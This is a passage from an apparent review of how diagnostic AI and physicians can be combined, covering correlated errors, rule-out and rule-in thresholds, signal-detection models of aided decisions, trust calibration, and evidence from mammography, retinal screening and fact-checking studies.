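If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the both-positive rule does the least harm, at 261 units, compared with 630 for the physician alone and 1,449 for the either-positive rule. The physician alone does the least harm when a miss is between about 52 and 70 times as bad, and the either-positive rule does the least harm above that range. These figures leave out the physician's time, which favours the both-positive rule.

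Böttcher and colleagues find that, for a given rule, the order of the two tests does not affect accuracy. If the physician read all 10,000 cases first and the AI then checked only the 580 the physician called positive, the both-positive rule would still produce 76.5 true positives and 50 false positives. But the physician would have read 10,000 cases instead of the 1,080 required when the AI goes first. In practice, the order matters to patients because it tends to determine the rule. Putting the AI first reduces physicians' reading by 89% under the both-positive rule but only 11% under the either-positive rule, so a hospital that does this to save their time has a strong reason to choose flagged-only review.

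That choice limits the sensitivity of the whole system to 90%. The AI removes 10 of the 100 ill people before the physician sees them, so even a physician who never made a mistake could find only 90. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in any such sequence, where a patient with a false negative on the first test never gets the second, however sensitive it is. The either-positive rule similarly limits specificity. The AI's 990 false positives count as positive whatever the physician thinks of them, so the combined specificity can't exceed 90%.

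### When both miss the same people

In practice, an AI and a radiologist seldom make independent errors. They tend to find the same tumours, because some are obvious and others hardly show on the image. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares an AI with radiologists' original mammogram readings for 454 cancers in South Korea, each in the opposite breast of a woman who had already had breast cancer. The AI and the radiologists both found 205 of the cancers, the AI alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145.

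With independent errors, about 145 cancers would have been found by both the AI and the radiologists, and about 369 by at least one of them. The actual figures were 205 and 309, so assuming independence underestimated detection under the both-positive rule and overestimated it under the either-positive rule, by 60 cancers in each case. The radiologists found 76% of the cancers that the AI flagged but only 21% of those it missed, well below their overall sensitivity of 54%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this as the general pattern when two tests depend positively on each other.

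One extra term corrects the formulas. Fanshawe and colleagues express it through the correlation ρ between the two readers' yes-or-no answers, measured separately among ill and healthy people. For ill people the term is

c = ρ × √(AI sensitivity × AI miss rate × physician sensitivity × physician miss rate)

Sensitivity rises by c under the both-positive rule and falls by c under the either-positive rule. The same calculation for healthy people, using specificities and false positive rates, gives more false positives under the both-positive rule and fewer under the either-positive rule. A correlation of 0.4 changes the example as follows.

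| Correlation | Both-positive: cases found | Both-positive: false positives | Either-positive: cases found | Either-positive: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 50 | 98.5 | 1,436 |
| 0.4 among the ill only | 80.8 | 50 | 94.2 | 1,436 |
| 0.4 among the healthy only | 76.5 | 308 | 98.5 | 1,177 |

Under the both-positive rule, a case is missed if either reader misses it, so fewer cases are missed in total when both readers miss the same ones. Each reader can correct the other's false alarms only if different images mislead them. Under the either-positive rule, each reader can catch the other's misses only if they miss different cases. False alarms from both readers count under this rule, so there are fewer in total when both readers raise them on the same images.

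In an extreme case, the second reading adds no sensitivity. Fanshawe and colleagues studied patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the two tests' errors were independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive would be expected to give 99% sensitivity. The actual sensitivity was 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cancers are too few to measure sensitivity well, but errors were also dependent among the 1,299 people without cancer, for whom the combined specificity was 86.4% rather than the 81.1% expected with independent errors.

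An AI and a radiologist differ more than two runs of the same test do. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examines 26 breast cancers that only one of the two had found. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. The researchers chose these cases because the two disagreed, so the sample doesn't show how common disagreement is, but the size difference suggests that AI and human readers have partly different weaknesses.

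### Rule-out and rule-in on mammograms

In a rule-out workflow, the AI clears low-scoring cases without a physician, so the pair follows the both-positive rule. In a rule-in workflow, the AI calls high-scoring cases positive without a physician, so the pair follows the either-positive rule. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how correlation affects each workflow when the AI's threshold stays fixed and the radiologist's caution varies. Varying the radiologist's caution traces an ROC curve for the pair. Under rule-out, this curve stops short of the top right corner because the pair can't raise more false alarms than the AI alone.

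They build these curves with copulas, which are functions that join two separate score distributions into one with a chosen degree of dependence. For a broad class of copulas, they prove that the area under the rule-out curve grows as the correlation among ill people rises and shrinks as the correlation among healthy people rises. Both effects reverse for rule-in. These directions match the table above, but the theorem covers every level of caution the radiologist might adopt.

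Mastrianni and colleagues then measured the correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologists' assessments in three sets of mammograms. In all three, it was higher for women with cancer than for women without it. The correlations were 0.40 with cancer and 0.09 without in American data from Emory University, 0.67 and 0.07 in data from Stockholm, and 0.45 and 0.29 in a Dutch reader study. These estimates are rough, particularly in Stockholm, where the radiologists recorded only whether to recall the woman. But the pattern favours rule-out and counts against rule-in.

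In the Emory data, the radiologists alone had 76.3% sensitivity and 76.8% specificity. When an AI with 72.3% sensitivity and 70% specificity ruled cases out, the combined sensitivity was 62.2% and the combined specificity 93.4%. Multiplying the rates as if the errors were independent would have predicted 55.2% and 93.0%, which is close for specificity but seven points too low for sensitivity. Even so, the radiologists lost 14 points of sensitivity, which would be hard to accept in a screening programme. Setting the AI to flag more cases, at 85% sensitivity and 50% specificity, reduced the loss to under seven points.

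The result was much better in Stockholm, where the AI outperformed the single radiologist (area under the curve 0.91 against 0.85). With the threshold set so that the AI cleared half of the healthy women, the radiologist's specificity rose by four to seven percentage points, depending on breast density, and sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 points. Rule-out can't catch cancers that the radiologist misses, and in the densest breasts sensitivity was 52% both with and without it. In the Dutch study, rule-out, rule-in and a mixture of the two all outperformed the radiologist, but none outperformed the AI on its own.

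These recalculations from existing readings assume that radiologists would remain as cautious as before once the AI had removed the easy negatives. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely, because radiologists change their thresholds when the prevalence of disease changes among the cases they read.

Shared misses also affect the count of cancers lost to rule-out. In an example from *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, the AI cleared 85,220 mammograms, including 223 from women with cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of these cancers, so the net loss was 141. The mammograms that the AI kept for review included 66 other cancers that radiologists had originally missed. The example assumes that radiologists with fewer images to read would find half of these, which would reduce the net loss to 108.

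### Two thresholds

An AI with two thresholds can rule cases both out and in. It clears everyone who scores below the lower threshold, marks everyone above the upper one as positive, and leaves the rest to a physician. The combined sensitivity is the share of ill people who either score above the upper threshold or score between the two and get a positive reading from the physician.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) called this approach decision referral. The study simulated it on German screening data, choosing the thresholds on one set of women and testing them on others. The table gives results from two screening sites whose images were not used to develop the AI. In the last three rows, the first percentage is the share of cancers that should score above the lower threshold, and the second is the share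 of healthy women who should score below the upper threshold.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations the AI cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

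The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist, but decision referral at the middle setting was better than the radiologist on both. This was possible because the AI decided only the cases with extreme scores, where it outperformed the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.982 on those cases, compared with 0.951 on all cases. The other two settings show that moving the thresholds still trades sensitivity against specificity.

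The simulation treated every automatic decision as final, so it does not account for radiologists who reject a correct warning. It also included only cancers that the original double reading had found, so the radiologist's 87.2% is a share of those cancers. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study. Four years later, according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), hospitals still do not use autonomous AI reporting on a large scale.

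In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) consider how wide the middle band should be when an organisation can carry out only a limited number of human reviews. They assume that the AI's score is a calibrated probability p and that the reviewer is always right. An automatic decision is then wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so review is most useful for cases where p is nearest 50%.

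That result assumes the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the most useful cases to review are those nearest the threshold probability of 10%. If the burden of each review is a tenth of the harm of a false positive, a perfect reviewer is worth using for every case with a probability between about 1% and 90%.

The band is much narrower when the reviewer makes mistakes. For a physician with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity at every AI score, review is worthwhile only between about 2% and 37%. Above 37%, the physician would dismiss so many real cases that acting directly on the flag would do less harm. Physicians probably miss fewer of the cancers that the AI scores highly, which would raise the upper limit.

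### Setting thresholds by reliability targets

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for placing both thresholds, called the Safety-Aware ROC (SA-ROC). The hospital chooses a minimum positive predictive value for automatic positives and a minimum negative predictive value for automatic negatives. The method then tries every threshold on local data and finds the widest ranges of high and low scores that meet the two targets. Cases with scores in between fall in a "gray zone" and have to be read by physicians. The size of this zone can be stated as a share of cases or as an area on the ROC plot, which equals the false positive rate at the lower threshold times the miss rate at the upper one.

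Kim and colleagues applied the method to two commercial mammography AIs that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The sample was 1,000 mammograms, 400 of them with cancer. The first AI had the larger area under the curve (0.928 against 0.882), and its gray zone shrank faster when the targets were below 95%. At a target of 100%, which allows no cancers among the cleared cases, the second AI cleared more mammograms than the first (290 against 167).

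Neither AI missed a cancer among the cases it cleared, and they differed only in how much reading they saved. Kim and colleagues nonetheless describe the first AI as operationally less safe under this requirement. The reversal is still a good reason not to choose an AI for rule-out by its area under the curve. That area averages over all pairs of ill and healthy people, whereas a 100% sensitivity target sets the lower threshold at the score of one patient, the lowest-scoring woman with cancer. A single cancer with a very low score can therefore greatly reduce the reading that an otherwise better AI saves.

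For the same reason, a threshold low enough to catch every cancer in the sample will eventually miss one. If new cancers come from the same population, on average one in 401 will score below the lowest of the first 400, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 134. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds based on so few extreme scores may be unstable.

Targets for predictive values are also hard to carry over to screening. One of the illustrative policies, for high-volume screening, requires a negative predictive value of at least 99%, which is demanding in a sample where 40% of the women have cancer. At 1% prevalence, a programme could meet that target by clearing everyone without reading any images. Leibig and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying the share of cancers that the lower threshold could miss.

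Radiologists were least accurate on the mammograms that the AIs cleared most confidently. At the 100% target, this group contained only women without cancer, so the radiologists could make only false positive errors. Many of their false positives were on images that an AI had scored as clearly normal, which fits the low correlations among healthy women in the Emory and Stockholm data.

### The AI as one of two first readers

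When physicians review only the cases the AI flags, nobody can catch the ones it misses. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a workflow that makes this possible by having the AI and a retina specialist each read every photograph of the back of the eye, without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second specialist decides. In the study, the second specialist's answer was also an independent reading, so the final decision was always the majority vote of the three.

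In the running example, a majority vote of the AI and two physicians with independent errors would find 95 of the 100 ill people and produce 119 false positives. One physician alone finds 85 and produces 495 false positives. The second physician would read only the cases where the AI and the first physician disagree, so the 10,000 people would require about 11,400 physician readings. Shared errors would make the real gain smaller.

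Baek and colleagues reconstructed the workflow from existing readings of 6,904 photographs from Seoul National University Hospital. Three specialists had labelled each photograph for macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) and retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein). The AI's thresholds came from earlier data, with a target sensitivity of 99%. The researchers compared this workflow with the conventional one, in which two specialists read first and the third arbitrates. Each table cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, and the ranges cover the three possible pairs of specialists.

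| Disease | AI alone | Three specialists | AI and two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 92.9%, 93.8% | 84.5%, 100% | 84.2–95.0%, 97.8–99.7% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 93.1%, 98.9% | 97.4%, 99.9% | 95.9–96.8%, 99.9–100% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 99.4%, 92.5% | 98.2%, 100% | 98.5–99.4%, 100% |

The AI cut the number of human readings per photograph by about half, from 2.00–2.10 to 1.02–1.11. For diabetic retinopathy, all three pairs did slightly worse with the AI than the three specialists did. The differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant, but a small loss is possible. On two of the three diseases, the AI was well below its 99% target, perhaps because the patients and cameras differed from those in the earlier data.

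The specialists' own labels helped set the reference standard, which favours the all-human workflow. On the other hand, the study left out photographs that even a senior ophthalmologist couldn't label, and two of its four authors work for VUNO, which makes the AI. None of the specialists saw the AI's output, so the results don't show how an arbitrator would react to it.

The specialists corrected most of the AI's false positives but far fewer of its false negatives.

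| Disease | AI false positives corrected | AI false negatives corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 230–338 of 358 (64–94%) | 2–20 of 67 (3–30%) |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 65–70 of 72 (90–97%) | 17–20 of 37 (46–54%) |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 490–492 of 492 (99.6–100%) | 0–1 of 2 |

The voting rule and the specialists' error rates largely explain the difference. Both specialists have to disagree with the AI to overturn it. When the AI wrongly flags a healthy eye, both have to call it healthy, which readers with high specificity nearly always do. When the AI misses a case, both have to find it. Two independent readers with 85% sensitivity would both find it only 72% of the time, and the cases that the AI misses are probably harder than average. One of the three specialists called 7.8% of the photographs positive for macular degeneration when 14.2% showed it, and so found at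 most 55% of the cases.

This favors setting the AI to high sensitivity in such a workflow, because the specialists remove most of the extra false positives but recover few of the misses. Baek and colleagues tested this by raising the AI's target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5%. For macular degeneration, one pair's combined sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 94.0%, while its specificity fell from 99.2% to 96.7%. Another pair's sensitivity rose from 92.1% to 97.3%, and its specificity fell from 99.1% to 96.6%. Human readings per photograph rose from 1.04–1.07 to 1.10–1.17. Sensitivity rose by 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points for diabetic retinopathy and by less than one point for vein occlusion.

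At the study's prevalence of 14%, the first pair's change would find 122 more cases and add 215 false positives per 10,000 photographs, or fewer than two false positives for each extra case. If the same changes in sensitivity and specificity held at 1% prevalence, they would add about 29 false positives for each extra case.

The benefit of a sensitive AI also depends on which specialists read with it. An extra detection by the AI counts only if at least one of the two specialists agrees, so a pair reluctant to diagnose the disease rejects many of them. With the AI's target at 99%, the two pairs that included the specialist who most readily diagnosed macular degeneration reached 91.6% and 95.0% sensitivity. The pair without that specialist reached 84.2%, about the same as the three specialists without the AI.

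## Where the best threshold lies when the physician can overrule the AI

The both-positive and either-positive rules assume that the physician gives the same answer whether or not the AI has flagged the case. But a physician who can see the AI's output has good reason to take it into account. A flag makes disease more likely, so the physician should accept weaker evidence on the image when the AI flags a case and require stronger evidence when it doesn't. This adjustment also affects which threshold is best for the AI.

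Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied the same problem in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor raises an alarm and a person checks it. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the monitor the best detection and false alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best results for the monitor and the person together. They also found that designers could improve results substantially by taking the person's workload into account.

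### A physician with two cutoffs

In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin proposed a model of how a person should use a yes-or-no aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as the most common account of such decisions. The AI and the physician each have some evidence about the patient, which the model represents as a number. The numbers follow one bell curve among healthy people and another of the same width among ill people. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the AI or the physician separates ill people from healthy ones. It can be calculated from any operating point:

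d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. A d′ of 0 is equivalent to guessing. A d′ of 1 allows 69% sensitivity with 69% specificity, and a d′ of 2.56 allows 90% with 90%. The mammography AI with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 would have a d′ of about 2.

The slope rule applies to a physician working without the AI, as it does to any other test. The physician should call a case positive if the evidence is at least β times as common among ill people as among healthy ones, where β is the right side of the slope formula and depends on prevalence and how bad each kind of error is.

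The AI's answer changes the probability of disease before the physician weighs the image. Meyer and Kuchar apply Bayes' theorem to get a separate requirement for each answer:

- after a flag: β × (AI's false positive rate)/(AI's sensitivity)
- after no flag: β × (AI's specificity)/(AI's miss rate)

At 1% prevalence, with a miss nine times as bad as a false positive, β is 11, so without the AI the physician should require evidence at least 11 times as common among the ill as among the healthy. If the AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a flag divides this requirement by nine, to 1.2, and the absence of a flag multiplies it by nine, to 99. The same faint shadow could therefore justify recalling a woman whose case the AI flagged but not one whose case it didn't flag.

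If the physician's evidence is on a scale whose zero lies midway between the two bell curves, each requirement becomes a cutoff at ln(requirement)/d′, where d′ is the physician's. The pair's sensitivity is then a weighted average, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out:

combined sensitivity = AI's sensitivity × physician's sensitivity after a flag + AI's miss rate × physician's sensitivity after no flag

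The combined false positive rate has the same form. All this assumes that the physician knows the AI's error rates, weighs the two kinds of error as the hospital does, and has evidence independent of the AI's both among ill people and among healthy people. The model is an idealization, since real physicians meet none of these conditions exactly.

### One AI in three arrangements

Meyer and Kuchar illustrate the two cutoffs with an AI and a person who each have a d′ of 1. Half the cases are positive and a false positive counts half as much as a miss, so β is 0.5. Without the AI, the person's best cutoff is −0.69. When the AI's threshold is −0.3, the person's best cutoff is −1.32 after a flag and 0.31 after no flag.

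They do not compare different AI thresholds for this example. The table below is a new calculation from their formulas. In it, the cases are patients and the person is a physician who always uses the ideal cutoffs. A miss counts as one unit of harm and a false positive as half a unit. The last three columns give the total harm per 1,000 patients.

| AI's threshold | AI's sensitivity, specificity | AI alone | Flagged-only review | Full review |
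|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 (best for flagged-only review) | 93%, 31% | 206 | 184 | 179 |
| −0.69 (best for the AI alone) | 88%, 42% | 202 | 187 | 175 |
| −0.3 (best for full review) | 79%, 58% | 211 | 203 | 172 |

The best threshold makes the AI more sensitive under flagged-only review than when it works alone, and more specific under full review. A hospital that used the full-review threshold for flagged-only review would lose the whole benefit of the physician's review, because the resulting 203 units of harm are slightly more than the AI causes by itself. The other mismatches do less harm. Keeping the AI at its stand-alone threshold adds only about three units in either workflow, much less than the 15 to 28 units that the physician's review prevents.

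Physician review helps mostly by reducing false positives. At its best threshold, the AI alone misses 58 of the 500 ill people and gives 288 false positives among the 500 healthy ones. At their best thresholds, flagged-only review gives 65 misses and 238 false positives, and full review gives 59 misses and 227 false positives.

To see why the two workflows pull in opposite directions, consider patients whose AI score is right at the threshold. In flagged-only review, flagging an ill patient helps only if the physician confirms the flag, and flagging a healthy patient does harm only if the physician confirms it. The AI's likelihood ratio at the best threshold is therefore

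β × (physician's false positive rate on flagged cases)/(physician's sensitivity on flagged cases)

In the example this is 0.5 × 69%/93%, or 0.37. Any physician who does better than guessing confirms a larger share of ill people than of healthy ones, so the fraction is always below 1. If we ignore the burden of reading, the AI should therefore always be more sensitive under flagged-only review than when it works alone, regardless of the prevalence and how harmful each kind of error is.

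In full review, a flag changes the decision only if the physician's own evidence falls between the two cutoffs. Stronger evidence leads to a positive call and weaker evidence to a negative one, with or without a flag. In the example, 59% of healthy people and 39% of ill people fall in between. The likelihood ratio at the best AI threshold is β times the healthy share divided by the ill share, or about 0.75, which is stricter than the stand-alone 0.5. The healthy share is larger because misses are the worse error here, which puts both cutoffs low on the physician's scale, where the evidence from healthy people is concentrated.

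### When disease is rare

In screening, the prevalence of illness and the relative harm of each error often favour specificity instead. If 1% of people are ill and a miss is about 50 times as bad as a false positive, β is about 2. This mirrors the previous example, with the ill and the healthy swapped. The best threshold for the AI alone now gives 42% sensitivity and 88% specificity, and the best one for full review gives 58% and 79%. Full review again moves the AI towards the middle, which here means higher sensitivity. The people a flag can affect now mostly have evidence high on the scale, and they make up a larger share of the ill than of the healthy.

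Flagged-only review has no such mirror image, because the physician sees only the flagged cases. Its best threshold gives the AI 72% sensitivity and 67% specificity, even further from the stand-alone setting. Both kinds of review are therefore a reason for a screening programme to lower its threshold if it would run the AI strictly without review. These sensitivities are low because a d′ of 1 is poor discrimination. Better readers would have higher figures, but review would still favour a lower threshold for such a programme.

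### The cost of reading each flag

These calculations treat the physician's time as free. If reading a flagged case costs r, in the same units as the two kinds of error, the likelihood ratio at the best threshold for flagged-only review becomes

(1 − prevalence)/prevalence × (physician's false positive rate × C_FP + r)/(physician's sensitivity × C_FN − r)

A higher r raises the whole expression, so the AI should flag fewer cases. Suppose that in the screening example each reading does a tenth as much harm as a false positive. The AI's best setting then moves from 72% sensitivity and 67% specificity to 59% sensitivity and 78% specificity, and the number of flags per 10,000 people falls from about 3,370 to 2,210.

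However, the burden of reading can never justify a threshold above the stand-alone one. At the best threshold, reviewing a case is barely better than leaving it unflagged. If that threshold were above the stand-alone one, acting on the flag without review would be better than leaving the case unflagged, and so better than reviewing it. The same would be true at every higher score, so the hospital should drop the review. In the example with equal odds of disease, dropping the review becomes better once the burden of a reading exceeds about 2% of the harm of a miss, because the AI flags about four fifths of the patients and the physician improves on few of its answers.

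Staff shortages affect the threshold in the same way as a higher r. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) derives a threshold for security alerts by subtracting a penalty for each alert an analyst reads and limiting how many alerts the analysts can take. When that limit is reached, the derivation increases the penalty on each alert until the volume fits. In full review the physician reads every case, so r affects the threshold only if flagged cases take longer than unflagged ones.

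Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, go further and retrain the AI itself to suit its user. In their model, a correct decision earns one point, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and working on a case without the AI has a cost. The user accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

user's accuracy − cost of working/(1 + penalty)

With a perfect user, a cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the cutoff is 75%. The user ignores the AI when its confidence is below the cutoff, so the team can benefit from an AI that is less accurate there but gives more confident correct answers. On hospital data for predicting deaths, training a simple linear model to maximize the team's expected score raised that score from 0.694 to 0.760 and lowered the AI's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. But the team's score on actual outcomes fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The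 principle is sound, but this experiment doesn't show that patients would benefit.

### How much an ideal pair can gain

Meyer and Kuchar computed the best d′ that a pair can reach when the AI's threshold and the physician's cutoffs are all ideal, and found a formula that comes close to it:

combined d′ ≈ √(d′_physician² + d′_AI² − 0.3 × d′_physician × d′_AI)

A physician and an AI that each have a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together, enough to raise both sensitivity and specificity from 69% to 74%. If the physician could see the AI's full score instead of a flag, and weighed it perfectly, the pair would reach 1.41.

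The gain is largest when the physician and the AI have similar abilities. A physician with a d′ of 1 gains little from an AI with a d′ of 0.5 (the pair reaches 1.08) and adds little to an AI with a d′ of 2 (the pair reaches 2.06). The AI from the earlier examples, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the physician with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity are well matched, with d′ values of 2.56 and 2.68. Together they could reach about 96% sensitivity and 96% specificity.

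That figure holds only if errors are independent and behaviour is ideal. AI and radiologists tend to miss the same cancers, and Meyer and Kuchar note that shared information lowers the possible benefit. Mastrianni and colleagues raise a more practical objection to calculations that choose both readers' thresholds together. A hospital may be unable to change a commercial AI's threshold freely, and nobody can set a radiologist's threshold to a chosen value.

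### Too much trust and too little

Meyer and Kuchar measure a physician's trust in the AI by the distance between the physician's two cutoffs, as a multiple of the ideal distance. The distance is zero for a physician who ignores the AI and infinite for one who trusts it completely and repeats its answer. The table gives new calculations from their model for three pairs, assuming that disease is as likely as not and that a missed case is as bad as a false alarm. Each percentage is both the sensitivity and the specificity.

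| d′ of AI and physician | Better of the two alone | Ideal distance | Half the ideal | Three times the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 69.1% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| 2 and 1 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 66.9% |

When the physician and the AI are equally accurate, the physician can badly misjudge how far to trust the AI and the pair can still outperform either one alone. When the AI is more accurate, the physician can add at most 0.7 percentage points, and one who trusts the AI too little and moves the cutoffs only half as far as the ideal makes the results 1.8 points worse than the AI's own. When the AI is less accurate, the danger is that the physician trusts it too much. As AI systems overtake physicians at more tasks, hospitals will more often face the problem of too little trust.

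Laboratory experiments suggest that this is the more common mistake with good aids. In the studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, people shifted their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough when the aid was informative, yet they also kept responding to worthless aids. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether blue or orange dots predominated in an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how two judges might combine their answers, and performance was closest to the two least efficient models. Also showing people the strength of the aid's evidence made little difference.

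Similar shortfalls occur in medicine. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists had a balanced accuracy (which gives both classes equal weight) of 0.698 alone and 0.743 with the AI's support, while the AI alone had 0.824. An AI that received the radiologists' assessments as an input had 0.841.

Agreement rates alone do not show whether physicians trust an AI too much. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones, but ideal physicians would also agree more often with whichever kind of result was more reliable.

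### Shared evidence

A physician can misuse a good AI even while judging its accuracy correctly. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study correlation neglect, the habit of treating two sources as independent when they rely on the same evidence. To show how much independence matters, they give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, where the AI and the physician each have 70% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. A positive call from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, while positive calls from both mean an 83.1% chance if the calls are independent.

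If both responded to the same shadow on the same X-ray, and the AI added nothing new, the true chance would still be 6.5%. A physician who overlooked the correlation would believe it was 83.1% and might start treatment.

Amin and colleagues build a model in which the physician and the AI each see part of a common pool of clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the physician already has. They find that a physician who neglects the correlation still benefits from any AI if the overlap is below one half. Above that, a weak AI makes the physician worse, because the harm from counting the same clues twice exceeds the value of the new ones. The AI becomes helpful only when its precision (how tightly its estimates cluster around the truth) exceeds

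(precision of prior knowledge + physician's precision) × (2 × overlap − 1)

When prior knowledge and the physician are equally precise and the overlap is 0.67, the AI needs at least 68% of the physician's precision to help. Above about 110%, the AI does better alone than with the physician. The pair is the best choice only between those limits, and never when the overlap is above 0.75.

The numbers apply to estimates of a continuous quantity, judged by squared error, so they don't translate directly into a threshold for flags. The paper's practical advice is more about which AI to choose than where to set its threshold. An AI trained to find what physicians miss would help them more than a more accurate one that finds what they already see. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap with what physicians see, because an AI that draws more clues from the same pool will pick up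 new and familiar clues in roughly constant proportions.

### Reduced effort

The AI's answer can also affect how hard the physician looks. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational decision maker who sees the AI's advice and then decides how much effort to put into gathering more information. An answer that seems conclusive may end the search early. In the model, the advice always leaves the decision maker better off once the saved effort is counted, but patients care about the quality of the decision, not how much effort it took.

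Chen and colleagues prove that with only two possible states, such as ill and healthy, advice never lowers the average quality of the decision. This holds for any set of treatments and a broad class of information costs. The physician may stop gathering information sooner, but on average the AI's information makes up for what the physician would have found.

This guarantee no longer holds when there are three possible states. In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition, a 60% chance of one that makes treatment harmful, and a 10% chance of a severe one. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 respectively. Without advice, the physician would investigate before deciding. The AI's advice can make the physician confident enough to skip the investigation, which makes decisions worse on average. Making the AI more informative can at first worsen decisions further, before more improvement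 makes them better.

The result is reassuring for a narrow question, such as whether a scan shows a clot, but less so for a radiologist who must also notice everything else on the image. It also assumes that the physician interprets the AI's advice correctly, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for one who overtrusts the AI and stops looking, even when there are only two possible states.

### Leaving the uncertain cases to people

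Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people respond to an AI instead of assuming ideal cutoffs. In the first stage of their fact-checking experiment, 1,501 members of the public each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with the help of a calibrated probability from the language model GPT-4o. Participants could search the internet, but the AI could not. The researchers recorded how often participants were right at each value of the AI's probability.

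When the AI gave a 50% probability, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people would have done better to accept its answer. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best design automates those confident cases and leaves the rest to people. The researchers then tested several designs on new participants.

| Design | Correct answers |
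|---|---|
| People without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People shown one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Confident cases automated, people judge the rest without the prediction | 74.7% |
| Confident cases automated, people judge the rest with the prediction | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between the AI and people gave better results than either alone. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest added 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The AI was uncertain about these remaining cases, and its predictions gave people little information.

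People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. They gave the AI's probability nearly the weight it deserved. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, but the researchers estimate that this reduced accuracy only slightly.

An August 2026 revision estimates the effect of using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access. The model was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best design would still send 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. This estimate is based on the behaviour of the original participants, not on a new experiment.

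The general idea of assigning cases by type has some support in radiology, though the gain measured on chest X-rays was modest. The best design closely resembles decision referral in breast screening, where a simulation also found that an AI and a radiologist did better by dividing the cases. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested the idea on existing chest X-ray readings, with a method that chose for each case between the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI. When human time was free, the method scored 0.025 higher, out of a maximum of 1, than using the best single arrangement for every case. As the assumed cost of human time rose, it left more cases to the AI.

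The finding that AI assistance adds almost nothing on uncertain cases is less secure, because Agarwal and colleagues weighted false positives and false negatives equally, and a hospital would not. The uncertain cases that matter to a hospital are those near its threshold probability, perhaps 10% or lower, where the AI's information might be worth more or less than it was around 50%.

Professionals may also make different mistakes. An earlier study with two of the same authors found that radiologists gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but were not overconfident in their own information. Training radiologists to trust the AI might therefore help, although it would not have helped the fact-checkers.

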